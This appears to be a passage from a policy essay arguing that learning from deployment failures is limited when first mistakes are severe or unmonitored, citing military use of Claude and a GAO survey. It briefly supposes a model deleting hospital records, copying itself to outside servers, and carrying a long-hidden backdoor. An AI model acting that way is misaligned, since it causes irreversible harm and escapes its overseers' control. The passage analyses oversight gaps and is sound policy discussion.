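Learning from use works best when the first failures are small and somebody can correct them. A developer can learn from a wrong answer to a customer with little harm done, but a model that deletes a hospital's records or copies itself to another company's servers may do serious damage the first time. A backdoor may also stay hidden through months of ordinary use.

The developer of a military model may be unable to monitor its use at all. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude, so it could have learned from mistakes on the Pentagon's networks only if the Pentagon reported them. The armed forces would have to do the monitoring, and the Government Accountability Office's survey of military AI projects suggests that some projects may go unmonitored.
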